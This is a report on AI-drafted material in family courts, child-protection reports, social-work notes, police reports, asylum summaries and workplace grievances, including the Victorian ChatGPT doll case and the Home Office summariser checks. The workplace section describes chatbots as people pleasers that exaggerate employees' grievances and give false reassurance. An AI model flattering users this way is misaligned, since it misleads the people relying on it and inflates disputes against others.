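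The commentary's main worry is enforcement. Its author doubts that people or software can reliably detect AI in a legal document without an admission, a clear drafting record or some obvious sign, and fears that parties will spend time and money arguing about it. In *Godwin*, the court learned about ChatGPT because Jason and Lucie mentioned it, even if they used a vague term. A witness who reads the case could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. CMS reports that regulators have since concluded that people should not use AI to produce witness statements until there is further guidance, and rule-makers have considered requiring a declaration.

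### A photograph of a medicine bottle in Kentucky

In July 2025, a Kentucky family court held a hearing on how two separated parents, Ms Adams and Mr Anderson, should divide their children's time. Adams testified that she had taken one of the children to an urgent care centre and left with medication. The court admitted her photograph of the prescription bottle into evidence.

Anderson asked the centre and the pharmacy for their records, and both told him they had none for the time in question. Two weeks after the hearing, he asked the court to punish Adams, alleging that her testimony was false and that she had altered the photograph or created it with AI. She denied it and filed more documents, which he said were also fake. On 22 August, the judge warned that she would go to jail if the documents and testimony were false, and her lawyer then told the court they were false. She pleaded guilty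 to contempt of court, admitted lying and apologised, and the judge sentenced her to 45 days in jail.

Adams appealed, and in *Adams v. Anderson*, decided in May 2026, the Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld the sentence (Berman, 2026, *Deepfake Photos Admitted*). One question was whether she had received a fair procedure. A judge can punish some courtroom misconduct on the spot, but nobody could have seen from the bench that the photograph was false. Because exposing the deception required Anderson's evidence, the appeal judges held that the family court owed Adams more than a summary process. They found no error in the process she received.

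Berman, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, calls the pictures deepfakes. But the claim that AI was used came from Anderson, who had also suggested photo-editing software. Adams admitted that the documents were false or altered, and the appeal judges called them "altered or fake". Her punishment did not depend on which tool she had used.

Berman stresses that Anderson had evidence, not just an accusation. Requiring evidence also protects honest parents, since anyone can claim that an inconvenient photograph came from an AI tool. Berman also thinks the case shows the need to start gathering evidence early, because Anderson apparently did not yet have the records when Adams first produced the picture. But Anderson's task was easier than that of a parent whom a chatbot has called a narcissist, because pharmacy records can settle whether a prescription exists but not a claim about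 someone's personality.

### A complaint about ChatGPT in Gujarat

Sometimes a parent's use of a chatbot becomes an issue in the dispute. LiveLaw's *In Custody Case Before Gujarat High Court Mother Alleges Father's Excessive ChatGPT* (October 2026) reported on a dispute over a young daughter in India. The case involved habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention that Indian parents also use to contest who has a child. The mother alleged that her husband's heavy reliance on ChatGPT had contributed to their marital problems. The court refused to interfere with her custody.

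Her complaint, like those of the spouses Harrison Dupré interviewed, is one side's allegation about how the other behaved at home. It is not a finding that ChatGPT harmed the marriage, and it differs from a case in which a father asks a judge to accept a chatbot's opinion of the mother.

### Why chatbot verdicts on parents rarely appear in judgments

Some parents probably do file such opinions. Some spouses in Harrison Dupré's article sent ChatGPT's analysis to their partners, and someone who does that could easily submit it to a judge too. These filings might not appear in published judgments, for several reasons.

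English family courts normally hear cases about children in private, and judges publish only a small share of their decisions. In the United States, trial judges often decide custody without writing an opinion that a legal database would collect. *Adams v. Anderson* became easier to find because the mother appealed.

Most disputes also end without a judge's decision. A father may send a chatbot's assessment to the mother's lawyer, or show it to a mediator, and the parents may then reach an agreement. Even when they don't, some documents stay out of the hearing. In *Godwin*, the district judge had ordered the parties to leave negotiating letters out of the trial documents.

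A judge who sees a chatbot's opinion may decide the case on other evidence without mentioning the opinion in the judgment. If the parent has copied it into a statement as their own view, the judge may never know it came from a chatbot. Published cases are therefore weak evidence of whether the practice is common or rare.

Professionals' reports pose a harder problem. A custody evaluator is usually a psychologist who interviews both parents, observes them with the child and advises the judge. A guardian represents the child's interests, and a therapist may write about a parent or child they have treated. If one of these professionals signs a report that a chatbot drafted, a parent might find out by obtaining the notes and drafts through discovery or by asking in cross-examination, but someone has to suspect it first. Clear public examples from private custody cases are hard to find, as they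 are for parents' own filings. A child-protection report from the Australian state of Victoria is better documented because a regulator investigated how a worker used ChatGPT.

Surveys of family lawyers could fill part of the gap by asking how often clients bring in a chatbot's opinion of the other parent, and how often that opinion reaches the court. Groeneveld's warning that both parents are probably consulting ChatGPT is one practitioner's view of likely behaviour. These surveys would still miss cases in which neither parent has a lawyer, and those parents may rely most on chatbots.

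### Tone labels in co-parenting apps

Many separated parents already write to each other through software that comments on their wording. Co-parenting apps such as OurFamilyWizard keep a record of the parents' messages, including when each was sent and first read, that either parent can take to court. Some American judges order parents who argue constantly to use such an app. OurFamilyWizard's ToneMeter flags wording that could seem aggressive or hurtful while a parent is still writing, and the parent can change the message or send it anyway.

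The warning is mainly for the writer. The useful evidence for a judge is the message itself, and none of the family cases above was decided on a tone label. If an app or a parent added tone labels to the messages in a court file, the labels could mislead in both directions. Suppose a father writes, "You were late again. Maya waited in the rain for 40 minutes." A tone checker might flag the message as accusing, although the important question is whether Maya waited in the rain. It might label "I'm sure your new friend will love meeting the children" as friendly, although both parents know that it is a threat to make trouble.

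These labels describe one message at a time, which is a much weaker claim than a chatbot calling someone abusive. Adding them up is riskier, because a total such as "he sent 62 hostile messages and she sent nine" depends on how the software treats blunt complaints but can be mistaken for an objective measurement. A parent who rewrites messages after each warning will also leave a politer record than an equally angry parent without the feature. That may be good for the children, since fewer insults reach the other parent, but it makes the record weaker evidence of character, because the record partly reflects who had help with their wording.

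### Help for parents without lawyers

Chatbots have also helped family courts and the people who appear in them. In *Re B*, a 2026 case about an eight-month-old child's fractured skull, both parents had learning difficulties that made an ordinary judgment hard to follow. After writing the judgment, Judge Hesford used a secure tool for judges, based on Microsoft Copilot, to produce a simplified summary and a version in bullet points. According to the Law Gazette, the judge noted that all the advocates found them "immensely useful".

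These summaries were also chatbot text about particular people in an official record. A mistake could have led the parents to believe that the judge had found something she had not. But the tool worked from a finished judgment, and the judge who wrote it could check the summaries against it. julia507 sees this as a model for using AI in family courts, because a human had already made the decision and took responsibility for it. The lawyers' praise is encouraging, though asking the parents what the judge had decided would give better evidence of whether the summaries worked.

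Some parents without lawyers also use AI for help with legal argument, which can lead them to cite false case law. In *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, a mother who had used AI cited judgments that did not exist. The Law Gazette reported that the Court of Appeal accepted she had not meant to mislead anyone and found it "entirely understandable" that people without lawyers turn to AI. The Family Court also dealt with hallucinations in *Re A, B, C, D* (2026). Wilson Solicitors' *Judicial warnings against unverified AI use* describes another case, in which a father's fabricated case law contributed to an order that he pay costs.

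Amr Abouelmagd fared better, obtaining a favourable Supreme Court order in December 2025 after arguing a cross-border custody case with ChatGPT's help. His experience shows that a parent can use a chatbot in a serious custody dispute and succeed. But one example can't show how often parents do better with a chatbot than without one, or how much of his result was due to ChatGPT rather than his own work and the strength of his case.

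## Child-protection, police and immigration records drafted with AI

Child-protection workers, police officers and asylum caseworkers now use AI tools to write reports, often without telling the person described. When a parent gives a judge a chatbot's opinion of the other parent, the judge knows which side it came from. An official's report carries more authority because readers assume that a trained person has looked into the facts.

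### The doll in the Victorian court report

The fullest account of such a case comes from the Australian state of Victoria. Victoria's child-protection service learned that a young child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, none against the child. Within days it judged the child to be at unacceptable risk, and the Children's Court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. To support a long-term order, the service then had to give the court a Protection Application Report, which describes the family, the risks to the child and how well the parents can keep the child safe.

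The child protection worker used ChatGPT when writing the court report in about September 2023. A year later the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*. The court report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later counted the same doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also called sexually violent behaviour "alleged misconduct" and played down the possible long-term effects on the child.

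The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the service submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's legal officers read it. The unusual language and weak risk assessment worried the officer, who suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, told the people affected and reported itself to OVIC.

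The doll passage was mainly an error of judgement, which is harder to catch than an error of fact. Comparing a report with the case file will expose a wrong date or an invented hospital visit, but here it would have confirmed that there was a doll and that the child had toys. The mistake was treating them as evidence of good parenting, and a reader could notice it only by remembering how the doll was described on an earlier page.

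In the custody example, the chatbot's language made the absent father look worse, while the Victorian report made the parents look better, which could have harmed the child. One plausible reason is that Protection Application Reports cover "family strengths and protective factors", and a chatbot given a heading and a few notes will usually write something under it, whereas a worker who knows the family can leave the section nearly empty.

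According to OVIC, the report's faults did not change what the service or the court decided. However, the court had already removed the child on an interim basis, and a lawyer caught the problem quickly. The department's reviewers warned that understating the harm could lead the service to do too little. The risk would have been much greater if the first court hearing had depended on this report, or if the lawyer had been too busy to read it closely.

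### How far the department could trace the use of ChatGPT

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the writing more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. The worker said this had gone on for about a month and included case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. Colleagues recalled it lasting three or four months, possibly longer, and said the worker had shown them how to use the tool with clients' names typed in. The worker denied entering personal information. The worker then resigned, which limited the department's inquiries.

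The computer records could not show whether the worker had entered names into ChatGPT, because an employer can see that a member of staff opened the website but not what they typed or what came back. OVIC therefore decided on the balance of probabilities that the worker had. It reasoned in part that someone trying to save time would be unlikely to remove every name and put them all back afterwards, especially someone who had missed the problem with the doll.

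Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling, overly positive descriptions and sentences that made no sense, none of them conclusive. One flagged description of a family's home mentioned empty pizza boxes, mildewed walls and a living room that was "a maze of toys, clothes, and scattered papers", and ended by calling the household chaotic. A chatbot could have produced these details from the words "very untidy", so the description alone does not show whether anyone saw them.

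The figure of 100 may include false alarms. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same document, and the unit had a separate problem with thin risk assessments, so a person's poor work could look like a chatbot's. The figure may also leave out documents whose writers edited the chatbot's text well. The reviewers thought that none of the other cases had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the doll report, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine samples.

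Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13 per cent, visited the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023. Many may have done nothing sensitive there. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed all of them to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. They mentioned translation, study and writing a small program for Outlook.

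In October 2024 a member of the state parliament asked the Minister for Children, Lizzie Blandthorn, to guarantee that the department had identified every child-protection document that might have come from an AI tool. The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that Blandthorn called it "a perfectly valid question" and said that the department was carrying out OVIC's recommendations. She did not give the guarantee, and the review had not given her grounds for one.

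### The privacy breaches and the ban

OVIC held the department responsible for two serious breaches of Victoria's privacy principles. The department had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate or to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Details of the mother, father, carer and child had gone to OpenAI, a foreign company, and the adults said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they found out. The accuracy breach bears more directly on chatbot assessments, because Victorian law counts a recorded opinion about an identifiable person as personal information. The praise for the parents' choice of toys was therefore inaccurate personal information, and the service had passed it to a court.

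The department had general rules on technology and privacy, and had mentioned the risks of generative AI to managers in three sessions in May 2023. It had no rules about ChatGPT for ordinary staff and had not blocked the site. In its formal reply, it accepted both breaches but called the episode an isolated incident and said OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this in the published report, because a report to the Children's Court about a child at risk is sensitive work. The department's statement that nobody could definitively confirm what the worker had typed was better supported.

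OVIC ordered the department to tell child-protection staff to stop using such tools, and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly. The department also had to prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Disobeying the order would have been a criminal offence. The department could have asked OVIC to lift the blocks early if it showed that it had better safeguards.

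The order required the blocks only until 5 November 2026, but set no end date for the instruction to staff. It is not publicly clear whether the department has kept the blocks since then. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), updated in June, still tells all the state's public bodies to keep personal information out of free, public chatbots and not to use them to make decisions or assessments that may have consequences for individuals.

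In one of OVIC's invented scenarios in that guidance, an employee submits a chatbot's evaluation of a prisoner seeking parole, and a supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report. In the real doll case, the manager signed the report, so a rule that relies on supervisors needs supervisors who have time to read critically. The June guidance covers only publicly available tools. OVIC deals separately with paid products in a secure environment, which public bodies are now buying.

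### Social-work notes made from recordings

Many social workers now use employer-approved software to write up visits and meetings. They record the conversation on a phone or laptop, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and an LLM turns the transcript into a summary, case note or assessment in the council's usual format. The social worker is supposed to check and correct the text before filing it. British products include Magic Notes, made by Beam, and Minute, which the government's AI team built for councils, according to *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025).

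Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) was part of a national effort in England to cut unnecessary work for social workers, who spend much of their time at a keyboard. Drafting records with AI is attractive because it could reduce that time and let workers look at the person who is talking instead of taking notes.

These tools have an advantage over the ChatGPT window that the Victorian worker used, because they start from what people said in the room, including people who disagree with the social worker. But the speech recognition may mishear a word, particularly from a young child or someone with a strong accent, and the LLM may leave something out or add an interpretation. In an invented example, a boy says, "Dad shouts when he's tired," and the summary reads, "The child reports verbal aggression from his father." The summary has turned shouting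 into a category of abuse and dropped the boy's explanation for it.

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of these tools in practice. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on care law. One social worker said a summary had mentioned suicidal thoughts although the client had never spoken of any. Another described a transcript that mentioned "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child had been talking about parents fighting.

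The second mistake is a factual error but probably a harmless one, because anyone reading the note would see that something had gone wrong. The mention of suicidal thoughts is more dangerous because it sounds like a normal entry in a case file, and a later reader who was not at the meeting would have good reason to act on it.

The interviews show that such errors happen, but 39 people's recollections cannot give an error rate. Many interviewees were enthusiastic and said they saved time. The Institute criticised councils for not finding out how well the tools worked. It described their approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker (2026), writing for the Institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, still sees a real prospect of social workers spending considerably more time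 with the people they support, if somebody reviews the output properly.

Social workers accept full responsibility for these documents, but the Institute found that they differ widely over how reliable the tools are and what checking them involves, according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. A council can therefore require human review of every note while two colleagues in the same office do very different amounts of checking. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Institute's warning that those who sign inaccurate notes could face professional or legal consequences. That gives them a reason to check, but it puts the burden on individual workers who usually did not choose the software.

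A recording also lets a parent who disputes "verbal aggression" ask what the boy actually said, provided the council keeps the audio or the transcript. If the council deletes both once the worker has approved the summary, the summary becomes the only account.

### Police reports written from body-camera audio

Police officers in the United States have a similar product. Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the country's police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and has an LLM write the report's narrative. The draft has gaps that the officer must fill in before editing and signing it.

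The software works from audio, so it also picks up background sound. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report-writing software when it produced a report saying an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant told the local station Fox 13 that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Like the fish fingers error, this one was harmless because nobody could believe it. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the software could have attributed a line of dialogue to the suspect, and the officer might have had trouble remembering whether the suspect had said it.

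A police report often records an officer's state of mind as well as events. Under American constitutional law, courts judge the use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, so what the officer saw and feared matters. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, criticised a federal agent for using ChatGPT to produce such an account. Body-camera footage showed the agent giving ChatGPT a short sentence about an encounter and several images, then asking for a report narrative. Ellis wrote in a footnote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage.

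Her remark about the mismatch is an inference, since she had not examined how ChatGPT worded each report, and officers wrote inaccurate accounts long before chatbots existed. Still, the episode is worse in one respect than the use of Draft One, which works from a body-camera recording of much of what happened. A chatbot given a one-sentence prompt has to supply nearly everything else, including details that could make the force look justified.

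In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence material cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to them that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired the same month amid wider criticism of how the force had gathered its evidence. Anyone could have checked a fixture list within a minute, but the false match stayed in the material because it supported a conclusion officers were already inclined to reach.

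### Laws that require a label

Some American prosecutors responded to AI-drafted police reports before legislators did. In 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept them. It was concerned that an officer might overlook a small error in a report, sign it, and so swear to something false.

Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports drafted with AI. Utah's law requires a report to disclose that generative AI helped to create it, and the officer must certify having checked it for accuracy. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the report must carry a prominent notice of AI use and the officer's signature. Police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and record who used the tool and which audio or video it worked from.

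The label alone helps a defence lawyer only a little, because it indicates that software may have chosen some of the words but not which ones. With the first draft, the lawyer can see whether the software wrote "the suspect lunged" and the officer kept it, or the officer added the phrase later. Either finding would be useful in cross-examination. The judge in *Godwin v Godwin* wanted to compare drafts in the same way but could not.

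The California rule also changes what the software must do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it did not keep the original draft. An Axon manager had explained that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. Storing drafts would create that work, but the same disclosure would help the accused, because the defence would use the drafts to find mistakes.

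### The missing country note on Morocco

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses Country Policy and Information Notes to summarise conditions in a country and advise its caseworkers on claims from there. In 2026 a senior judge considered the case of a woman whose asylum claim the Home Office had refused, relying on a note that supposedly confirmed she could safely return to Morocco. julia507 reports that the judge found that the note appeared never to have existed and that the refusal letter bore the hallmarks of AI use.

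The Home Office first pointed to an archive that did not contain the note. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the department later produced a different, unpublished internal document that it had not disclosed during the proceedings and that did not support the same conclusion about Morocco. The judge considered that it would be "an extremely serious failing" if AI had invented the note. He compared relying on a document that never existed to relying on "bogus evidence", and treated it as a serious procedural irregularity whatever the note's origin.

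That caution is right, because a tired caseworker could also have misremembered the internal document's title and filled in its conclusion from habit. It makes little difference to the woman, because the refusal rested on a source that did not exist, so she could not read or answer it.

In a comparable Canadian case, the Federal Court found in November 2026 that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation in removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016, and that the error undermined the decision (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). A false citation in an official's decision is a factual error that someone can prove by looking for the source. Opposing lawyers can catch a litigant's invented judgment, but when an official cites a false source, the person who needs to check it may speak little English, have no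 lawyer and be facing removal from the country.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office also openly uses two AI tools of its own in asylum cases. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about country information and policy, and became available to all of them in July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation followed in April 2026. It summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview for the official who decides the claim, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Connecting the Moroccan letter with either tool would be a guess.

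An asylum applicant can correct the interview record but doesn't see the summary. This is a serious gap because a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a man might give two different dates for his arrest and immediately explain that he had confused two calendars. A summary that included both dates but omitted the explanation would make him look like a liar, and asylum decisions often depend on whether the official believes the applicant.

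The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22 per cent) failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The department has not published its marking form, so it is hard to say how many of the 45 contained something that could affect a decision. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot, published in April 2025, found that 9 per cent of summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, also found that errors were more common in the later checks than in the pilot. If the two exercises used similar criteria, the tool has done worse in ordinary use than in testing.

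Home Office specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group. A small sample can estimate an error rate well enough, and having a specialist re-examine every case would be wasteful, but sampling does not catch errors in the summaries left unchecked. Applicants outside the sample depend on the caseworker to compare the summary with the transcript. They cannot ask for that comparison if they don't know a summary exists, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them.

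Illingworth tried to reconstruct the department's unpublished prompt, sat a mock interview and ran the summariser on it a hundred times to see how the summaries varied. The real prompt may give different results, so the test shows only that a system of this type can describe the same interview in different ways.

The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes its spokesperson saying the tools "cannot be used in isolation". This is accurate in that the tool does not write "refuse" or "grant", but an official who reads a summary first will approach the transcript with a view of what matters in it, if they read the whole transcript at all. The borders inspector had already described the effectiveness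 and reliability of one of the tools as varied, and has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners want the Home Office to suspend both tools.

### Time saved on paper and in practice

Public bodies mostly justify these tools by the time they save. Axon has advertised that Draft One saves officers about an hour a day, and the sergeant in Heber City estimated that it saves him six to eight hours a week. But people are poor judges of how much time they save, especially when a new tool makes a boring task feel easier.

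The best test of whether AI helps police officers write reports faster is *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Each report was randomly assigned to be written with or without AI help. Across 755 reports, the help made no significant difference to how long officers took, and a comparison covering a full year and more than 6,000 reports gave the same result. The trial covered one police department and an early version of the software, so a newer version elsewhere might do better. Even so, the result gives police chiefs a reason to time reports themselves before accepting a vendor's claim that the software saves time.

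The Home Office's pilot evaluation estimated that the summarisation tool saved 23 minutes per case and the policy search tool 37 minutes per search. These figures are plausible, but much of the saving on summaries comes from not reading the interview transcript. Caseworkers who check the summary against the whole transcript may save very little time, but without that check they will miss the kind of error that the specialists found in 45 of 203 cases.

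The social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study also reported saving time, but the researchers interviewed them and did not time their work. A council could test whether the savings are real by randomly assigning the tool to some visits, measuring the total time spent writing and checking, and having a second social worker compare each note with the recording. The second social worker would need to look for errors of judgement as well as errors of fact. A check of the facts alone could pass a report like the one about the doll, because the doll existed.

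## Chatbots in workplace grievances, investigations and dismissals

An employer that investigates one of its workers often has an interest in the result, and usually nobody outside the company checks the investigation unless the worker brings a claim. In Britain the process tends to start with a written complaint, called a grievance. An investigator interviews the people involved, decides whose account to believe and writes a report. A manager may then hold a disciplinary hearing and dismiss the worker, who can appeal to another manager and then go to an employment tribunal. Employees and managers can use chatbots at every stage.

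### Grievances drafted with a chatbot

A chatbot can help an employee who finds it hard to put a complaint into words. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, acknowledges in a draft of its *Guidance note on the use of Gen AI* (2026) that these tools can help self-represented litigants express themselves more clearly.

Employers mostly see drawbacks in employees' use of AI for grievances. *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a poll of 200 human resources professionals by the British law firm Irwin Mitchell. Sixty per cent suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance, and 52 per cent said AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, citing legalistic language and a lack of personal context. A third had dealt with a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed the employee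 had prepared with AI.

Irwin Mitchell overstates the poll at the start of its press release, where it claims that 60 per cent of UK businesses had recently handled grievances generated by AI. Respondents reported only suspicions, and one suspected grievance was enough to count. Managers are also unlikely to notice a short, clear complaint that a chatbot helped to write. The ones they recognise are probably long and legalistic, and those would be hard to resolve whoever wrote them. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it advises employers on such disputes.

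Its head of employment, Elaine Huttley, calls AI "a people pleaser" that often exaggerates how far the employer has breached the employee's rights and how much compensation might follow. AI can also exaggerate what a colleague did. In an invented example, a hotel waiter complains that a chef threatened him during a busy dinner service. The chef says he shouted a warning about a hot pan. The waiter types "he screamed at me and I was scared" into ChatGPT, which drafts a grievance alleging "a sustained pattern of intimidation". The investigator must then ask the chef about a pattern that the waiter never described.

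The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that HR staff have to consider each point in a long grievance even when the claims lack merit. They can't discard a grievance just because a chatbot wrote it. New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026) summarises an argument by the lawyer Andrew Diver that employers must still investigate fairly under the code of practice from Acas, the public body that helps settle workplace disputes. Diver also warns against relying on AI-detection software.

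### Two Australian workers

In 2026 the Fair Work Commission ordered a woman who had made a bullying complaint not to use AI for future correspondence with her employer. Her messages appeared to be AI-generated, and the Commission called them lengthy, repetitive and often accusatory. It found it "unsurprising" that the employer had largely stopped replying. But it also found evidence for parts of her complaint, including that defamatory emails about her had circulated and that someone had kept inappropriate records about her appearance, according to Owens, in *Will Employment Tribunals Ban The Use Of AI?*, a law firm's commentary. *Should AI-written grievances be banned?* (2026), by BrightHR, a company that sells HR services, goes further and says the Commission upheld her complaints.

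The order restricts the tool, but the problem was the length and tone of the messages, and people can write long, accusing emails without help. Limiting the number and length of her emails would have addressed the problem directly, and the employer could easily have checked whether she complied. Owens suggests that employers in this position hold a short meeting and ask the employee to confirm or rank the concerns.

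Marcus Wibmer, a software developer in Sydney, lost his job after a similar exchange of emails. Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* reports that in May 2025 a colleague criticised his work and Wibmer replied "far q", later calling it a typo for "far out". He complained of bullying, then turned down the apology his colleague offered when they met. He then used AI to draft a series of long emails to managers, which raised the dress code, sexual harassment and whistleblower protection, and he consulted ChatGPT on his phone during some meetings. His employer, Fujifilm Data Management Solutions, dismissed him that August as "ungovernable".

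The Commission's deputy president, Tony Slevin, upheld the dismissal and found that AI seemed to have given Wibmer "a false sense of security" that his messages were acceptable. That fits the research on sycophancy, but the chatbot was only part of the cause. Wibmer said he had reviewed and edited the drafts, and Slevin thought none of it would have happened if Wibmer had accepted the apology. FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* reports that the Commission later refused him permission to appeal.

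### Interviews

Cochrane, Netherton and colleagues (2026), in *UK Trends and Developments*, suggest that employers can also use AI to take notes at witness interviews, summarise evidence and prepare chronologies, as long as people oversee the results. Preparing chronologies is probably the safest of these uses, because an investigator can check each entry against a dated document.

Interview summaries can go wrong in the same ways as the social workers' notes. Suppose a receptionist at the hotel tells the investigator she heard shouting from the corridor but couldn't make out any words. If the summary reads "a witness corroborated the complaint", a manager may conclude she heard the threat.

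Workers don't always get to see what witnesses said. *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2025) concerned Alom, an employee of Britain's financial regulator who quarrelled with a colleague in January 2020. That evening she received a long, threatening, anonymous email. An HR manager interviewed her twice and concluded that Alom had probably sent it. The regulator dismissed him in 2021 over that email and another in which he had disclosed a confidential recommendation. It never gave him the transcripts of the colleague's interviews.

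Judge Auerbach held that this did not make the dismissal unfair. Alom had both emails and Oakley's report, so he knew the case against him, and the managers who decided the case had not seen or relied on the transcripts. A manager who pastes interview transcripts into Copilot and reads only the summary has still relied on the transcripts. A worker in Alom's position would then have a much better argument for seeing both the transcripts and the summary.

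### Deciding whom to believe

The regulator's cyber-security team had found no evidence that Alom sent the anonymous email. Oakley decided that he had, mainly by considering who could have known the details in it. These included the colleague's place on a master's course and a security guard having escorted her to her car. Oakley also thought Alom had been evasive when asked directly about the email. The employment tribunal agreed that only Alom or the colleague could have written it, and that the colleague was unlikely to have written an email accusing herself of cheating.

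A chatbot could help with this kind of reasoning by listing every detail in the email and where else it appeared in the file, for the investigator to check. Asking it which of two people sounds more truthful is riskier, because it has only the texts, and these were often produced in different ways. At the hotel, the waiter's account is a first-person statement polished by ChatGPT, while the chef's is an investigator's third-person notes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, changing only the narrative voice altered about a quarter of the verdicts. That figure may not apply to disciplinary files, but the result is a good reason not to ask a chatbot who sounds more truthful.

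The tribunal noticed that the anonymous email resembled Alom's other correspondence in syntax and style, which counted against him. Chatbots also weaken this kind of clue, because if two employees both write with ChatGPT, their messages may resemble each other more than either resembles its sender's unaided writing.

### The report and the test for a fair dismissal

Addleshaw Goddard has seen managers paste investigation notes and draft outcomes into AI tools, and HR teams use them to check replies to grievances. The firm does not say how often. An AI check can improve a report if it catches an allegation that the investigator forgot to answer, but using the tool does harm if a manager asks it whether the notes justify dismissal and copies the reply into the findings.

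A dismissal for misconduct must also pass the *Burchell* test of genuine belief, reasonable grounds and reasonable investigation. Suppose the hotel manager gives ChatGPT the interview notes, asks whether the chef is guilty, reads "On balance, the allegation is substantiated" and dismisses him.

Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) argue in *Generative AI and dismissal* that a tribunal may doubt whether a manager who relied on a chatbot's answer held a genuine belief in the employee's guilt, because the law requires a person to form that belief and a chatbot cannot. That is a serious risk if the manager copied the answer without reading the investigation notes. But people often form sincere beliefs on somebody else's word, and a manager who found the answer convincing does believe that the employee is guilty.

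Showing reasonable grounds would be harder. The evidence on whether the chef made a threat is the waiter's account, the chef's explanation and what the receptionist heard. ChatGPT's conclusion adds no evidence to these. If that conclusion also relies on the receptionist having confirmed the threat, the manager's belief rests partly on testimony that the receptionist never gave.

Using ChatGPT may also weaken the investigation. It can't find out whether there was a hot pan, or whether a camera covers the kitchen door. It might suggest asking, if the manager's question invites that, but a tidy conclusion gives a busy manager a reason to stop investigating. The tribunal does not expect a perfect investigation, only one within the range open to a reasonable employer. If the dismissal is unfair, the tribunal can still reduce the chef's compensation to reflect the chance that a fair process would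 also have led to dismissal.

Rhodes and Hornsey advise managers to use generative AI only after reviewing the evidence and reaching a decision, to help draft the outcome letter. They cite no decided case in which an employer dismissed someone on a chatbot's opinion. They rely on general principles and on cases about HR departments that influenced a manager too much.

### The script in *Alom*

In *Ramphal v Department for Transport* (2015), a manager investigating an employee's expenses first drafted a report recommending a final written warning. After months of suggestions from HR, the manager changed the finding to gross misconduct and dismissed the employee. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that HR should advise on law and procedure and leave the question of guilt to the manager.

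*Alom* concerned how far an employer can script a disciplinary hearing. Esther Grey, who worked in employee relations, wrote a script for Graeme McLean, the manager in charge of the hearing. Most of it was an agenda, but it also had McLean call the anonymous email "one of the most unpleasant emails I've read" and tell Alom that an earlier answer had been "evasive", a word that also appeared in McLean's dismissal letter. Alom argued that McLean had made up his mind in advance.

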